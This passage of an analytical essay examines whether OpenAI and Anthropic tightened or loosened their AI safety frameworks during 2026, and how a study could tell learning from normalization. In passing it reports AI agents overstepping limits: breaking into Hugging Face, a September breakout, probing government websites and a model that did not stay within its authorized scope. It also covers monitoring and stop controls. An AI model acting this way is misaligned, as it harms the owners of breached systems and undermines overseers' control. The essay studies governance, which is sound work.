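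Someone applying the test would count this provision as a sign of normalization. But OpenAI wrote the conditions down in advance, and outsiders can at least check whether it announces an adjustment. They can't easily check OpenAI's own judgement about risk.

A policy can also require so little that a company has no need to break or loosen it. Barkett and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Sam Coggins and colleagues of what OpenAI's framework requires and what it only allows. The analysis's title states that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". If Coggins and colleagues are right, OpenAI could comply fully and still leave a danger unaddressed, and a study of only broken or loosened rules would miss the problem.

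The framework's wording has already caused one dispute. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the framework required for a model with a "High" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said the model had not shown that ability. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach reportedly ran independently for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's condition. It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke a limit in February, because the two sides disagree about where the limit was.

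On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. It wanted the new version to cover training as well as release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the breach and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. If OpenAI was learning from failures, we would expect it to tighten its rules after an incident and a test result, but in August the new rule was still only a plan.

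### Decisions that cost something

It costs a company very little to announce a stricter policy, so decisions to stop work are better evidence. The developers made several in 2026:

| Decision | Prior rule | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, August | Yes, for models at the Critical level | The Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September | Only for the affected activity | A new breakout, and reports about government websites |
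| Anthropic's halt to cyber evaluations, July | No published rule known | OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unknown | Two months of bad publicity about similar behaviour |

The August pause is the clearest case of a company applying a limit it had already set. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level, while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out that level for Astra. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks) on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run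 on hold.

At least one of OpenAI's new safeguards must have been a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach, although the company told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". By its own account, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using internet tools "immediately following" the breach. Its requirement to monitor all use of Astra with tools, however, came after the finding of 7 August. The breach and the finding can't be separated as causes of the two-week pause itself.

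The pause was short, but OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. This may have been consistent with a rule meant to allow time for safeguards, but OpenAI alone decided when the safeguards were good enough.

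The September pause went further than any known rule required. OpenAI's August procedure covered only the activity that set off an alert, but after the 20 September breakout the company also stopped training and testing its most capable models, for 11 days in all, as it disclosed in November. OpenAI's own monitoring had found the problem, which supports the view that the company was learning from failures. But news reports linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed government websites, so publicity may have affected how much work it stopped.

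OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations because of what it found. No outsider had accused it of anything at that point. The company later said it had also paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

The shelved release is harder to assess. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes a model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and gave up whatever revenue it would have earned. The model had not caused a public failure, so the company was acting on a test. Whether this was a limit set in advance depends on whether OpenAI had fixed a pass mark before it saw the results. Releasing the model would also have risked the company's reputation after a summer of agents breaking into other people's systems.

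Publicity and learning can work together, since a scandal can bring a safety finding to the people who control the budget. The difference between them should appear later, when public attention moves elsewhere.

### What happened after October

OpenAI kept working on its controls. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was working on a framework. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, it described how it now contained its models. It had cut off frontier training environments from the live internet and built a "Control Room" that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. (A faster switch doesn't cure the kind of confusion among staff that delayed the stop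 in September.)

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* had asked in August whether the next framework would make the emergency safeguards permanent. By the end of November, OpenAI seems not to have published one. Until it does, it can drop a safeguard without revising any public rule, and the policy test would miss the change.

On 30 November, OpenAI called for shared capability thresholds, partly so that careful companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage. It said its September pause had hurt its competitive position. This is a reasonable argument for common rules, but it also shows that companies still face pressure to loosen their own.

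Anthropic also announced a delay that day, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that no incident had caused the delay. If so, Anthropic raised its standard before a failure, which explanations based on publicity about a particular accident or on normalization would not predict.

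Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can tell when the work is good enough. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. The blogger accepts that something was probably moved, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently didn't treat the delay as a serious loss, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

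An existing rule may also have taken effect at an inconvenient time. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, reports that Anthropic activated part of its scaling policy just before its stock market listing on 19 November. If the report is accurate, at least part of the weakened policy still had consequences.

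Some of the non-binding goals have also produced results. In February, Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method of attacking its weapons safeguards that was at least as good as all the outside testers in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October. Anthropic graded its own work, but it had published the target and the standard of comparison beforehand.

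### Why the test can mislead

There are very few revisions to study. Suppose rivals make 12 important releases a year at random times, and a coder counts a revision as following a competitive event if a release came in the previous 30 days. A revision on a randomly chosen date would then qualify with a probability of

1 − e^(−12 × 30/365) ≈ 0.63

Anthropic's record includes about three clear cases of loosened limits. The probability that all three would follow a release by chance is 0.63³, or about 25 percent, so finding that they all did would prove little. Safety incidents were also frequent in 2026, so almost any revision that year followed one.

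A company's practice can be stricter or looser than its written policy. Anthropic chose to delay a model within eight months of dropping its pledge to pause. A study of policy texts would record the dropped pledge but not the delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July, which OpenAI denies. If the report is true, the people applying OpenAI's framework changed, and comparing versions of the text would not show it.

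The old rule may also have been a bad one. Anthropic's first policy required tests with enough safety margin to give warning before a model had been scaled up sixfold, but the company found that its techniques couldn't predict that far ahead with confidence. Removing a rule that nobody can follow can be an improvement, because employees who see it kept learn that rules are optional. But the danger it was meant to prevent remains, and a company that has learned from the failure should be able to name another safeguard. Version 3.0 of the policy provides one only in part, because a risk report tells the public about a danger but doesn't stop the company from proceeding.

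### What a careful study would need

Researchers would have to include every developer with a published policy, not just the two with the best-known revisions, and fix their definitions of safety findings and competitive events before looking at the dates. At least two people should code each change independently, without knowing the company or the date. They should record separately whether the rule became stricter, what reason the company gave and whether the evidence supported that reason. The researchers could then compare the real revision dates with randomly chosen ones to see how often the same pattern would arise by chance.

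Publication dates alone can't show whether a rival's release prompted a company to revise its limits. The company may publish a revision a week after the release but have started drafting it six months earlier, so the study would need drafts and minutes. It would also need records of what companies did, including delayed releases, missed tests and exceptions that managers approved. Companies are unlikely to hand over these documents voluntarily, although regulators or courts might obtain them.

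Researchers may learn most by recording how close a model was to breaking a rule when the company changed it. If companies loosened 6 in 10 of the rules that a model was about to break but only 1 in 10 of the others, it would be hard to believe that they were just correcting bad rules. Some difference would be innocent, because people examine a rule more carefully when it is about to apply to them. Researchers would therefore also have to count the rules that companies kept or made stricter even though this delayed a model.
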